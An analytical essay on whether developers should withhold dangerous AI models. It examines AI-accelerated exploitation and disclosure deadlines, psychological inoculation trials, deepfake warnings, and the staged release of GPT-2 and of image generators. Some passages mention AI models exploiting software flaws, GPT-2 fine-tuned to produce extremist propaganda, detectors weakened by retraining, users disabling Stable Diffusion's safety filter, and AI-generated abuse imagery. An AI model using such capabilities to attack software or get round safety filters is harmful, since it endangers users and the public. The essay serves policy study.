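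Attackers were already getting faster before these models existed. Google's security firm Mandiant estimated that the average time from patch to exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. AI can't explain most of that fall. More recently, according to Digital Today, attackers used a flaw in the programming tool Langflow 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in another tool, Marimo, after 9 hours and 41 minutes. Google's *M-Trends 2026* report describes attacks that began before defenders had deployed patches.

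These figures cover only exploited flaws, and attackers never use most flaws, so they are a poor estimate of how soon an attack will follow a typical patch. They do show how little time defenders can have in the worst cases, and defenders often can't tell in advance which flaws those will be. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in the Anthropic test as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them.

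Even a vague warning can now be enough for an attacker. Schneier on Security's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) quotes an open-source developer who knew only roughly what a flaw was and used AI agents to find an exploit before the public patch. The programmer Simon Willison took this as a sign that open-source projects need new ways of handling secret flaws. Project Zero's early notices are also riskier than they seemed in 2025. They name only the product, which is much less than the developer knew, but an attacker can now have a model search that product at little cost.

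### Is 90 days still the right deadline?

The case for 90 days of secrecy depends on attackers not finding the same flaw in the meantime. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that the standard process rests on the false assumption that the person who reports a flaw is probably the only one who has noticed it. Silvanovich agrees that AI has made it more likely that several people, some of them criminals, will find the same flaw.

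Suppose there is a chance q each month that an attacker finds a flaw independently. The chance that this happens within m months is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

The values of q in this example are invented. If q is 2%, three months of secrecy carry a risk of about 6%. If AI raises q to 20%, the risk is about 49%. Cutting the deadline to one month reduces it to 20%, provided that the maker finishes the patch by then. Otherwise, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker, including those who would never have found it.

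In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter disclosure deadlines. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* that Project Zero will publish 90 days after its report whether or not a patch exists. It no longer allows an extra 30 days after a patch, because attackers can learn almost everything from the patch. Silvanovich argues that withholding details after a patch is released gives users a false sense of secrecy. Arghire (2026) gives the dates of further cuts to the deadline in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) distinguishes flaws by severity. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic's new limits apply in 2027.

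| Organisation | When | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | From 2000 | 45 days |
| Project Zero | From 2014 | 90 days |
| Project Zero | From 2021 | 90 days, plus 30 for users to install the patch |
| Anthropic | April 2026 | 90 days, plus a further 45 |
| Project Zero | New policy of November 2026 | 90 days, patched or not |
| Project Zero | From February 2027 | 60 days |
| Project Zero | From January 2028 | 30 days |
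| Anthropic | In 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others |

Software makers may not be able to meet these limits. The companies that Project Zero reported flaws to in 2021 took 52 days on average to fix each one, so they would have missed a 30-day deadline for many of them. They also have more flaws to fix now. Silvanovich writes that her team finds several a week in products where it used to find a few a year. The shorter limits will also apply to open-source maintainers, many of whom are unpaid (Shepherd, 2026, *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*).

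AI can help software makers write and test patches faster, and Project Zero is giving them more than a year to prepare for the 30-day limit, so its phased approach is more sensible than an immediate cut. But nobody has measured how makers respond to a 30-day deadline when AI also increases the number of reports they receive. The studies from the early 2000s can't show this, because the makers they covered had far fewer flaws to fix at once.

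A shorter deadline also doesn't reduce the time users take to install a patch. Silvanovich wants makers to deliver updates faster or find other ways to protect users while they wait. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) suggests that organisations might eventually use AI agents to find and patch flaws in the software they run, without waiting for its maker. A large bank could perhaps do this safely, but a small clinic would have trouble checking that such a patch hadn't broken its patient records.

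Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* is more optimistic about the long run. It argues that attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months looking for one flaw that automated tools had missed. If AI makes every such flaw easy to find, defenders can find them too. The argument is a good one where software makers can use strong models and deliver updates quickly, but finding flaws doesn't help people whose devices no longer get updates.

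### When the approach carries over to AI

Coordinated disclosure has worked best when the finder could identify someone able to fix the flaw, the fix was cheap and complete, and users received it automatically. Many software flaws don't meet all of these conditions. In the honeypot study, 77 of the 328 flaws had no patch from the maker. Lin, Hassan and Adams found that when several companies' products share a flaw, the median delay between the first and last patch ranges from 35 days to more than a year. The first company's patch can show attackers how to break into the products that are still unpatched.

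| Danger | Who can fix it | The fix | How people get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a web browser | Its maker | Usually cheap and complete | Automatic update |
| Flaw that many products share | Several makers | Complete once each has added it | Separate updates, sometimes months apart |
| Flaw in an old factory controller | Its maker, if still in business | May require stopping the machine | An engineer installs it |
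| A model's general hacking skill | Nobody | None that removes the skill from every model | Not applicable |
| Cloned voice that fools a bank's voice login | The bank | Another way of checking identity | The bank changes its login |
| Cloned voice that fools a relative on the telephone | Nobody in particular | Partial, such as calling back on a known number | Each person has to learn it |

Automated hacking only partly meets the conditions. Nobody can patch a model's general skill, but its developer can use the model to find individual flaws and report them before releasing it. Makers can then fix those flaws, which addresses part of the danger. The reports are never complete, because a later model may find flaws that this one missed. Reporting helps least with equipment that is slow to update, such as medical devices and industrial machines.

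The evidence on deadlines therefore supports withholding a hacking-capable model for a limited time while software makers fix the flaws it finds. It provides much less support for withholding the model until all software is safe, since that will never happen. If most of the remaining flaws are in equipment that nobody will update, further delay helps little unless the owners use the time to replace the equipment or disconnect it from the internet.

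With voice cloning, the answer depends on whom the criminal is trying to fool. A developer that can clone a voice from a short recording could privately warn banks that use voices as passwords and give them a deadline to stop. The deadline would work much as it does in software, because the banks are few enough to contact and each can fix its own system.

No such arrangement can protect a grandmother who gets a call from someone who sounds like her grandson. She can hang up and call his usual number, but only if she knows that voices can be faked and remembers this while frightened. A private warning to companies would not reach her, so a public demonstration is more justified here than for a browser flaw. Its value depends on whether warning people makes them better at recognising deception.

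## Experiments on warning and inoculating people

Since the early 1960s, psychologists have studied whether warning people makes them harder to manipulate. Their experiments are the closest available test of the exposure claim.

### Inoculation theory

The social psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 that people could acquire resistance to persuasion much as they acquire immunity from a vaccine containing a weakened germ. They would learn to answer a weakened version of an argument before they met the full version.

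An inoculation has two parts, a threat and a refutation. The threat is a warning that somebody will try to mislead you, which gives you a reason to be on guard. The refutation shows you an example of the misleading argument and the answer to it, so that you have rehearsed a reply before you need it. Depending on the treatment, people either read the refutation or have to work it out themselves.

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) included a trial of this classical kind. One group read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the climate, and their estimate of the share of experts who agree fell from 84% to 80%. Another group first read a message that prepared them for such claims, and their estimate rose from 85% to 92% even though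 they saw the same petition. The message therefore probably informed them as well as protecting them.

A refutation of this kind protects people only from arguments that somebody has foreseen. In most recent research, people therefore learn to recognize the techniques that many falsehoods share, such as frightening language or invented experts. This approach also spares researchers from having to decide which political claims are true. It suits the problem of dangerous AI because a developer can't predict which lies people will tell with its model but may know what kinds of deception the model makes easier.

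### The Bad News game

In the online game Bad News, players act as producers of fake news and try to gain followers without losing credibility. The game rewards them for using six techniques: discrediting opponents, stirring up emotions, setting groups against each other, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling. More than a million people have played it.

Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, asked more than 14,000 players of a fake news game to rate the reliability of the same headlines before and after playing. Players trusted the fake headlines less afterwards. The perceived reliability of headlines that used conspiracy theories fell by 20%, according to Neuroscience News' *Fake news ‘vaccine’ works*.

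That study had no control group, so players may have become warier because they were seeing the headlines a second time. Melisa Basol and colleagues corrected this in 2020 with a randomised trial of 198 people, about half of whom played Tetris instead of Bad News. Belief in false tweets fell more among the Bad News players, with an effect size of d = 0.60. The measure d, used throughout this research, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much people vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.6 means the average treated person does better than about 73% of untreated people.

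### Short videos

Few people will spend a quarter of an hour on an educational game, so researchers have also tried videos short enough to run as advertisements. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five, each about 90 seconds long. Each warns viewers about a manipulation technique, explains it and gives a harmless example, such as a scene from the cartoon *Family Guy*. One covers emotional language and another false dichotomies, which present two options as if there were no others.

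The researchers tested the videos in randomised trials with 5,416 Americans. Participants watched one of the videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten invented social media posts. About half were manipulative, and the others were neutral versions of similar posts. The videos improved people's ability to recognise the techniques, with effect sizes from 0.28 to 0.68. The effects on judging which posts were trustworthy (0.10 to 0.32) and on choosing which to share (0.10 to 0.22) were smaller.

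Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within a day, some viewers saw a question asking which technique a headline used. The researchers compared their answers with those of similar users who hadn't seen a video, 22,632 answers in all. Viewers did better by h = 0.09, just below the 0.10 the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. An h of 0.09 is a difference of at most about 4.5 percentage points.

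A later trial on Instagram reported a far larger gain. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second video about emotional manipulation, with the made-up headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as its example. One to ten days later, 60% of the viewers who answered a poll recognised manipulation in another headline, compared with 38% of the control group. After five months, the figures were 66% and 44%.

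The difference of 21 points probably overstates the video's effect. Instagram doesn't allow true random assignment, and only people who had watched at least half the video could enter the treatment group. The researchers had to reach 188,137 people in the control group to get 403 answers, but only 45,285 viewers to get the same number. Viewers were therefore about four times as likely to respond, which suggests they were more interested in the subject to begin with. The YouTube estimate is more reliable. Even a small effect may justify the expense, though, because the Instagram video cost less than one cent each time it appeared.

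### How fast the effect fades

Maertens and colleagues measured how long inoculation lasts in five experiments with 11,759 people. They tested some participants immediately, others after 8 or 9 days, and others after 29 days. Some of the 29-day group also received a booster after 8 or 9 days. The table gives each effect as d, relative to people who were not inoculated.

| Treatment | At once | 8–9 days | 29 days | 29 days, with a booster |
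|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the climate consensus | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Bad News game | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video about emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost more than 60% of its effect within a month, and the game lost most of its effect within nine days. The video started with a smaller effect but kept more of it. The paper's abstract says videos can work for a month, but its discussion says their effect lost significance within two weeks. The figures in the table come from the largest video experiment and support the abstract.

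That experiment also compared three booster videos. One repeated the original, one reminded viewers how to spot manipulative language, and one told them only that misinformation was a threat. The effect was largest with the reminder, at 0.44. With either of the other two it was about 0.25, hardly larger than with no booster. Across the experiments, how much people remembered predicted their resistance better than how motivated they felt.

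These results suggest that the feeling of threat, which is central to McGuire's theory, matters mainly because it gets people to learn something. If that is right, a developer won't help the public much by announcing only that its model is dangerously persuasive. It would help more by showing how the model persuades people and what they can do when they notice it. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these experiments heard from an AI company.

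### Discernment or general suspicion

Trusting fake headlines less isn't necessarily an improvement, because people may have started to distrust all headlines. For example, a hypothetical reader sees ten true headlines and ten false ones, and at first believes eight of the true ones and four of the false ones. After a warning, the reader's beliefs could change in two ways.

| | True headlines believed | False headlines believed | Judged correctly | Discrimination (d′) |
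|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 14 of 20 | 1.09 |
| After, if more sceptical | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 14 of 20 | 1.09 |
| After, if more discerning | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 1.68 |

A researcher who measured only belief in false headlines would report the same success in both cases, even though the sceptical reader now believes fewer false headlines but rejects more true ones.

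Signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, separates the two changes. If H is the share of true items that a person believes and F the share of false ones, discrimination is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. Response bias, the general tendency to doubt, is −½ × (z(H) + z(F)). In the example the sceptical reader's bias moves from −0.29 to +0.29 while discrimination stays exactly where it was. When people give ratings on a scale, researchers can instead calculate how often a person rates a random true item above a random false one. A result of 0.5 means that the person is guessing, and 1 means that they never go wrong.

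General suspicion does more damage when most of what people see is true, as most news is. Suppose the same reader sees 90 true headlines and 10 false ones. The reader would misjudge 22 headlines before the warning, 38 after becoming more sceptical, and 20 after becoming more discerning.

Some mistakes, however, do more harm than others. A grandmother who doubts a frightened call from her grandson and rings him back loses a minute if the call was genuine. Urgent requests for money are rare and easy to check, so it makes sense for her to suspect all of them. Being equally suspicious of medical news could lead her to refuse a vaccine that works.

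### The dispute over the games

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) used signal detection theory to reanalyze five earlier studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!. They concluded that when the true and fake items were comparable, the games made people more inclined to call everything false but no better at telling the two apart.

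The original 2019 study showed a small gain in players' ability to tell true headlines from fake ones. But it had only two true headlines, one about Donald Trump wanting a border wall and one about Britain leaving the European Union. Players had heard both many times and rated them 6.1 out of 7 before the game, so becoming more suspicious in general could hardly change those ratings. The fake headlines, such as one about a delayed season of *Game of Thrones*, were much easier to doubt. In Basol's trial the true items were more obscure, and players came to distrust them too, but the published analysis left those items out.

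*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) then reported new data. Four teams of Canadian students each repeated Basol's trial with eight true tweets instead of three, and had 353 participants in total. Players' belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 and their belief in true ones fell by 0.51, and they didn't get better at telling the two apart.

One exception was a study of 1,002 people in India, where discrimination rose by a moderate 0.45. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, noticed that all participants had seen one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set may have been easier. They repeated the study with 150 Indian participants, half of whom saw the sets in the opposite order, and found no improvement. The explanation remains uncertain, because participants who saw the headlines in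 the original order didn't improve either, and a trial of this size could have missed a very small effect.

| Study of Bad News | People tested on the game | Change in discrimination (d) | Change towards doubting everything (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roozenbeek and van der Linden | More than 14,000 | +0.17 | +0.40 |
| Basol's trial | 96 | +0.09, not significant | +0.47 |
| Graham and colleagues | 180 | Not significant | Significant increase |
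| Indian study | 1,002 | +0.45 | +0.15 |
| Seabrooke and colleagues | 150 | Not significant | Not significant |

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that the game doesn't make people better at telling true news from false because it teaches them to spot false stories but gives them little practice in recognising true ones. The warning signs it teaches also occur in honest reporting, since reputable newspapers publish polarised stories too.

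Several inoculation researchers have tried to fix this. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises that gave players feedback on their judgements. In one experiment with 2,558 people, those who did the exercises improved their discrimination by 0.06, while those who only played the game didn't improve. The exercises also limited the growth in general suspicion. Seabrooke and colleagues consider a discrimination gain of this size negligible.

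### The reply from inoculation researchers

Proponents of inoculation answered the statistical criticism in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), which reanalysed 33 experiments with a total of 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos made people better at telling misinformation from reliable information, and that neither made people more suspicious in general.

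On discrimination, the two sides may disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Nearly all the estimates that Seabrooke and colleagues list for Bad News are slightly above zero, though few are statistically significant, and combining many of them could well reveal a small but real gain. It is harder to explain why Simchon and colleagues found no increase in suspicion when most individual studies of the game found one.

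In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the cognitive scientist Stafford says the new analysis moved him back towards thinking that inoculation works. His remaining doubt is that all 33 experiments came from one extended research group. If the group's false items shared clear but unrealistic signs of falsehood, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news. More experiments of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem.

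An earlier review, Lu and colleagues' *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023), also found that inoculation improves discernment, but it covered texts and videos as well as games. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that, in the game studies both sides had analysed, Lu and colleagues' review also found mostly lower trust in real news.

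The evidence is therefore better for videos than for games. The laboratory trials of videos included neutral posts, and viewers learned to tell them from manipulative ones. But telling loaded language from plain language is easier than telling truth from falsehood, because false claims can also be written in plain language. The YouTube and Instagram trials can't show whether viewers became too suspicious, because every headline in them was manipulative.

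Other kinds of warning have the same drawback as the game. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips, and news coverage of misinformation. They found that all three reduced belief in false information but also made true information less credible. None of the three combined a warning with a rehearsed refutation, so the study was not an independent test of inoculation, although Stafford presents it as one. It is still relevant because public argument about a dangerous AI model would reach most people as news coverage. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a similar result from 2020, in which a general warning about misleading posts lowered belief in both true and false headlines.

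### What people do in a social media feed

In most of these trials, researchers ask people outright whether a post is manipulative, but nobody asks them that when they scroll through social media. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests Roozenbeek's video on emotional language in a more realistic setting. Participants saw the video partway through a simulated feed, and the researchers recorded what they read, liked and shared.

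Four experiments with 3,832 participants tested the video. It reduced the sharing of manipulative posts in only one of them, by 0.16. In that experiment, the feed contained only invented posts that were either emotionally manipulative or neutral. The effect disappeared when the researchers added posts with other kinds of manipulation, such as personal attacks. The video also did not make people less likely to share emotional posts when the feed consisted of real tweets.

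The result with real tweets is weaker evidence against the video than it looks, because many emotional tweets are honest and there is nothing wrong with sharing them. The experiment with mixed manipulation is stronger evidence, because its posts came from the same research that had shown the video to work, and people still didn't apply what they had learned.

*Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) reported a better result in a simulated feed. Among 2,430 people in Britain who were shown real examples of misinformation, inoculation reduced how often people engaged with those posts, and did so more than labelling the posts as false. The two studies used different treatments and different posts, so they don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that inoculation can change behaviour, but not reliably when people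 have to notice the manipulation unprompted.

### Deepfake warnings and the liar's dividend

Readers can check a headline's wording for manipulation, but a good deepfake (a realistic synthetic video or recording of a real person) may have no noticeable signs of being fake. In that case, warning people makes them aware that fakes exist but doesn't help them identify one.

John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested such warnings in two survey experiments published in 2022. They told some participants about deepfakes before showing them political videos. The warnings didn't help people spot manipulated videos. Like the sceptical reader in the earlier example, participants who were warned became more likely to think that the videos they watched were fake, including the real ones. Nearly all political videos voters saw at the time were genuine, so the warnings probably caused more mistakes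 than they prevented.

Seeing a deepfake can have a similar effect. In 2020 Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick reported an experiment with about 2,000 people in Britain, using a fake video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump. Some participants saw only a deceptive clip, while others saw the full version, which reveals how its makers produced it. The clips didn't deceive significantly more people than the full version, but they left more people unsure what to believe. Participants who were unsure trusted news on social media less.

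Vaccari and Chadwick's result supports demonstrations that include an explanation over fakes that circulate without one. It doesn't show that either is better than showing people no fake at all, because everyone in the experiment saw some version of it. They also didn't test whether people who saw the version with the explanation could recognise another deepfake later.

If people doubt genuine recordings, dishonest politicians can benefit by dismissing true stories as false, an advantage called the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured it in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician called the story false. This denial won the politician more support than silence or an apology when participants read about the scandal, but it had little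 effect when they saw video of the politician's words.

That suggests that most people still trusted video during the experiments, between 2020 and 2022. Video generators have improved greatly since, so the protection may have weakened. The two lines of research also suggest that public warnings about deepfakes could extend the liar's dividend from text to video, though neither tested this directly. Warning people only that anything could be fake would be the most likely to do this. Teaching them how to check a recording, for example by looking for the original broadcast, gives them a reason to believe genuine evidence as well as to doubt fakes.

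Training seems more promising than warning. Seabrooke and colleagues report that in another experiment, inductive learning markedly improved how well people told real images from AI-generated ones. In inductive learning, people practise on many examples and find out each time whether they were right, instead of memorising rules. This teaches them to recognise real images as well as fakes, whereas the Bad News game neglects real content. But people trained on one image generator's output may be learning its particular flaws, and they would need new training once a better generator lacked those flaws.

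### From headlines to AI persuasion and scams

The inoculation trials used posts and headlines that people had written, and participants only had to judge them. A chatbot can hold a conversation and answer each objection. It can also keep its language calm, which would leave someone who has learned to look for words like "terrifying" with no warning sign. Technique-based inoculation might help if it covered what such a system does, such as flattering the user or citing evidence that doesn't exist, but the trials don't show that it would.

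Telephone fraud with a cloned voice also differs in that the target can hang up and call back, without having to identify the voice as fake. That rule is easier to teach than how to recognize a fake, and it still works when voice cloning improves. But in Wang's experiments, participants forgot or ignored a lesson minutes after hearing it, even though they weren't under the emotional pressure of a distressed caller.

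Timing matters more for warnings than for software repairs. A patch keeps working after it is installed, so early notice is almost always better, but the effect of a warning starts to fade within days. If a developer expects criminals to have a good voice-cloning tool in six months, a single public demonstration now would leave people poorly prepared when the scam calls begin. Banks could use all six months to change their procedures, but the public would need reminders shortly before the calls begin and again afterwards.

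If the protective effect is small, a demonstration can also do more harm than good by helping criminals only slightly. For example, if publicity makes each attempted fraud 10% less likely to succeed but leads criminals to make over 11% more attempts, there will be more victims. Criminals can learn little from publicity about a technique they already use, so even a modest benefit is worth having in that case. But the evidence on inoculation is too weak to justify showing them techniques they don't yet use.

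None of these trials gave participants a dangerous tool. Bad News comes closest, because its players produce manipulation themselves, but the designers weakened the examples and made them humorous. The evidence for the game is also worse than the evidence for videos that explain a technique. These experiments therefore support explaining manipulation techniques to the public, but they provide no evidence that people need access to a model that can carry them out.

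These experiments also cover only harms that an alert person can prevent. A patient can't protect a hospital's records by being suspicious, and public awareness doesn't fix the software that runs a water plant. To help against hacking, a demonstration has to change what engineers and managers do.

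## Case reports: language, image and voice models held back from 2019 to 2024

Four decisions by AI developers to hold back a model are old enough to show how companies, researchers and criminals responded. OpenAI held back a language model in 2019, an image generator in 2022 and a voice-cloning tool in 2024, and Anthropic held back a chatbot in 2022. The important facts in each case are how long the delay lasted, what rivals and defenders did in the meantime, and what harm followed.

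### GPT-2: nine months in four steps

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt for several paragraphs. It was weak by later standards. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), users needed a few tries to get a good sample. Even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, it did well only about half the time, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. But OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce spam and abuse. The company published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

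OpenAI knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and giving the two largest to selected partners for study. A model's size is its number of parameters, the values it learns during training.

| Version | Released in 2019 | Credibility of its news articles, out of 10 |
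|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | February | – |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion (the full model) | November | 6.91 |

The credibility scores come from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University, one of OpenAI's four partners. In an earlier test, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, but a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. For the scores in the table, a program produced the articles without human selection. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

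OpenAI took these results as a reason to release the full model, since it was only slightly more convincing than the version already public. This argument is reasonable for the last step, but a developer that releases a model in small enough steps can make the same argument at each one.

Another partner, a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, tested whether extremists could use GPT-2. The centre fine-tuned copies of the model on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and the copies produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. An existing detector missed most of this text but almost never flagged human writing, so if it flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a group of accounts, investigators would have good reason to suspect that the accounts were using a language model.

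OpenAI chose these partners itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 Stanford University report, suggests that a neutral board should decide who gets early access, so that partners needn't fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

### What defenders did with the nine months

Much of the work went into detecting generated text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes a detector that recognised the full model's output about 95% of the time. OpenAI thought a practical system would need 99.9% or better. If 100 of every 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind, it catches 95 machine-written posts but also flags 495 human-written ones. About five in every six flagged posts are then human-written. At 99.9%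 accuracy, the detector would wrongly flag only about 10.

The detection research also bears on whether defenders need the model itself. GROVER's developers, whose similar model writes fake news, argued that the best detector of generated text is the model that generated it, which would favour release. Solaiman and colleagues found instead that their best detector, built on a different model not designed to write text, outperformed one built on a GPT-2 of equivalent size. Training such a detector requires many samples of GPT-2's output, which OpenAI had published in May, but does not require the weights. A developer can therefore sometimes help defenders by publishing a model's output while withholding the model. This works less well against attackers who retrain the model. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's simpler detectors fell to 76% on text from a GPT-2 further trained on Amazon reviews,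 and researchers need the weights to study such variants.

People could also get better at spotting generated text. Untrained readers improved from 54% to 72% when they used a tool that highlights unexpected words. In another study, paid online workers did no better than chance, while university students who first went through several examples together did much better.

But research results reduce harm only if somebody applies them. OpenAI's timeline of the months up to August lists papers, new models, meetings on publication rules and testimony to Congress, but no social media platform, newspaper or school that changed how it worked. Schools had three years before ChatGPT to prepare after the report by Solaiman and colleagues, which predicted that education might need to track how students produced a text, for example how long they took to write it.

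### Outside groups copy the model

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Several developers followed OpenAI in withholding models. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington initially held back the larger versions of GROVER, and Hugging Face kept some of its models private. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, trained a model of the same size as the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. *Addendum*, an evaluation of his model, shows that it performed significantly worse than the original.

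Two master's students at Brown University did publish their copy of GPT-2, in August 2019, shortly after OpenAI released the third version of the model. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, in *OpenGPT-2*, estimated that the copy cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. The students had never worked on language models before, and their copy matched GPT-2 on most of the tests they ran. OpenAI had therefore kept a model of this quality from the public for about six months, rather than the nine it took to release the full GPT-2.

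The students worked from OpenAI's paper and adapted code that GROVER's makers had published for other researchers. Both projects had withheld their largest models while publishing much of what an outsider needed to build one. This supports the point that rivals are rarely independent, and it suggests that withholding weights alone gains little time when training is cheap.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. By then other groups had released larger language models, so withholding it no longer protected anybody. OpenAI said it had kept to its original schedule to give later developers a test case of a complete staged release.

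OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by that point. It had watched forums where people organise disinformation and harassment, and found some users discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but none writing the code to do it. Those involved showed little technical skill, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the interest to media coverage of the announcement. This is a mild example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, since the warning gave people an idea they might not otherwise have had. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't observe skilled criminals or governments by watching forums.

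Either the delay prevented misuse or the model was never very dangerous. The students' release makes the second explanation more likely, because anyone could download a similar model for more than two months before OpenAI finished releasing GPT-2, and no visible wave of abuse followed. Jack Clark, who worked on the decision at OpenAI and later joined Anthropic, revisited it in a 2024 essay. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, concludes from the essay that people may correctly foresee a danger and still have little chance of predicting when it will arrive. Willison adds that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20.

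### Publicity-seeking and blocked research

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some researchers considered the original decision a sensible precaution and others a publicity stunt. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction from academics who work on language, many of whom thought the model was nothing special. In tweets collected by the technology site Packt Hub, the researcher Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing science, and Mark Riedl said that withholding the model made it look more impressive while preventing anyone from checking the results.

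OpenAI did seek publicity, giving selected news outlets limited access to a demonstration before it let most researchers test the model. That doesn't prove its concern was insincere, since a company that wants the public to prepare has to attract attention somehow. There is more specific evidence for the charge that withholding the model blocked research. The Brown students tried several times to ask GPT-2's creators about details of the model and its tests, without success. Official partners needed extensive legal negotiation to get access, and OpenAI concluded that no standard agreement would suit everyone.

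Hugh Zhang made the fullest case for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). He argued that deceptive technologies, such as photo editing, lose most of their power once people know they are possible, while knowing about destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, doesn't protect anyone. In his account, Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that photographs could be altered, whereas Photoshop did little damage because everybody knows about it. Zhang accepted a short delay for particularly dangerous deceptive tools, provided that the developer committed to a release date.

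Zhang's argument supports publicity better than release. The public learned what GPT-2 could do from the announcement and from TalkToTransformer, a website that let anyone try the smaller versions. His comparison with Photoshop also looks too optimistic, because the later experiments on warnings found that people who learned to suspect fakes often came to doubt genuine material too. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply published in The Gradient, objected that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media to learn what was true.

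### Image generators in 2022

OpenAI announced its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and admitted users gradually from a waiting list. It had removed explicit sexual and violent pictures from the training data, and it blocked prompts that broke its rules. Because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, the company could also ban people who kept submitting such prompts.

Stability AI published the weights of a comparable model, Stable Diffusion, that August, after a leak cut short its staged release. Solaiman notes that serious research on a system's social effects usually takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, but users who ran the model on their own computers could switch it off.

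In September, about five weeks after Stability AI's release, OpenAI removed the waiting list for DALL-E 2. It had also begun to let users edit pictures of real people's faces, which it had previously forbidden. OpenAI said that watching how people used the model had helped it improve the safeguards enough to widen access. The timing fits that explanation, but it also fits a commercial one, since a waiting list makes less sense once a free alternative exists.

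The most serious documented abuse of openly available image models is the creation of sexual images of children. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and has it removed, reported that users of one dark web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal under British law. The charity warned that offenders could download everything they needed and produce images offline, where nobody could detect them.

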